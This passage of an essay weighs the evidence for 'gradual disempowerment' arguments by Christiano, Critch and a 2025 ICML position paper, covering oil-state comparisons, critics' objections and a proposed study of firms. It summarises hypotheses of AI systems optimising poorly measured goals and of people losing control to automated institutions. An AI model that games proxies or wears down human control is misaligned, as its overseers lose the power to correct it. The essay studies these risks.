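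The 2025 authors' agreement with their sources is some evidence for the idea, because they thought about it for a long time, had every opportunity to find a flaw in it and staked their reputations on it. But readers who found the older posts unconvincing had less reason to write a long paper extending them. Although Hanson and Ngo put their doubts in writing, most sceptical readers probably just moved on, so the people who developed the idea were likely to be those who found it plausible.

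The writers all think people could lose influence gradually, but they give different reasons. Accepting the 2025 paper's claim about institutions that no longer need workers gives no extra reason to accept Christiano's claim that training favours goals that are easy to measure. The paper can therefore strengthen the case for the shared outcome without strengthening the case for Christiano's mechanism.

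The same caution applies to the older works, since Critch credited Alexander's ascended economy as a forerunner and Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in the 2019 post was new. It also applies to the critics. Greenblatt's first objection linked to Kosoy's and Christiano's replies from 2021, so a reader persuaded by all three has mostly been persuaded by one argument. Roger's three conditions for keeping owners in control are a better reason to revise one's view, because they are specific enough to check and did not appear in the 2021 thread.

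### What is new evidence all the same

Evidence is just as good when the person presenting it already believed the conclusion. Political scientists studied oil states to understand taxation and democracy, not AI, and the value of their findings doesn't depend on whether Kulveit had read Christiano. The same is true of the figures for consumer spending and labour's share of income. These findings and figures are the 2025 paper's best reasons for a reader to change their mind.

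The comparison with oil states gives some support to one step in Critch's 2021 production web story, that companies turn on people only when they no longer need to appease them. This helps Critch because the story simply assumed that step. The comparison does little for the rest of the story. It doesn't show that competition would push owners to give up control, because the rulers of oil states generally keep it.

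Christiano gains less, because oil revenue has nothing to do with whether machine learning produces systems that optimize for poor measures of what people want. Evidence for that would have to come from AI systems, or perhaps from cases like the New York crime figures that Clarke described, where an institution improved its numbers faster than the thing they measured.

The authors may also have chosen their examples because they fit. Someone who already expects institutions to neglect people they don't need will think of oil states sooner than of countries that extended pensions and health care to citizens too old or ill to work. A fair test would be to take all the states that came to depend less on their citizens' work or taxes and count how many became less responsive to them. Political scientists could do this without taking any view on AI.

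Publication at ICML provides a small amount of independent support, since the reviewers presumably included people who took no part in the forum debates. But the conference accepted the paper as a position paper, which means the reviewers found its view worth discussing, not that they judged its forecast to be right.

Critch and the 2025 authors most need to show that organisations which keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Christiano and Greenblatt both think keeping control could be only a small disadvantage, and so far each side has mostly argued from invented companies. Real firms now differ in how much they let AI decide without human review. Following two groups of firms that differ in this way but are otherwise similar for several years would show whether the cautious ones lose customers and investors, and whether the gap closes as the technology improves. This evidence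 would not depend on who ran the study or which posts they had read.
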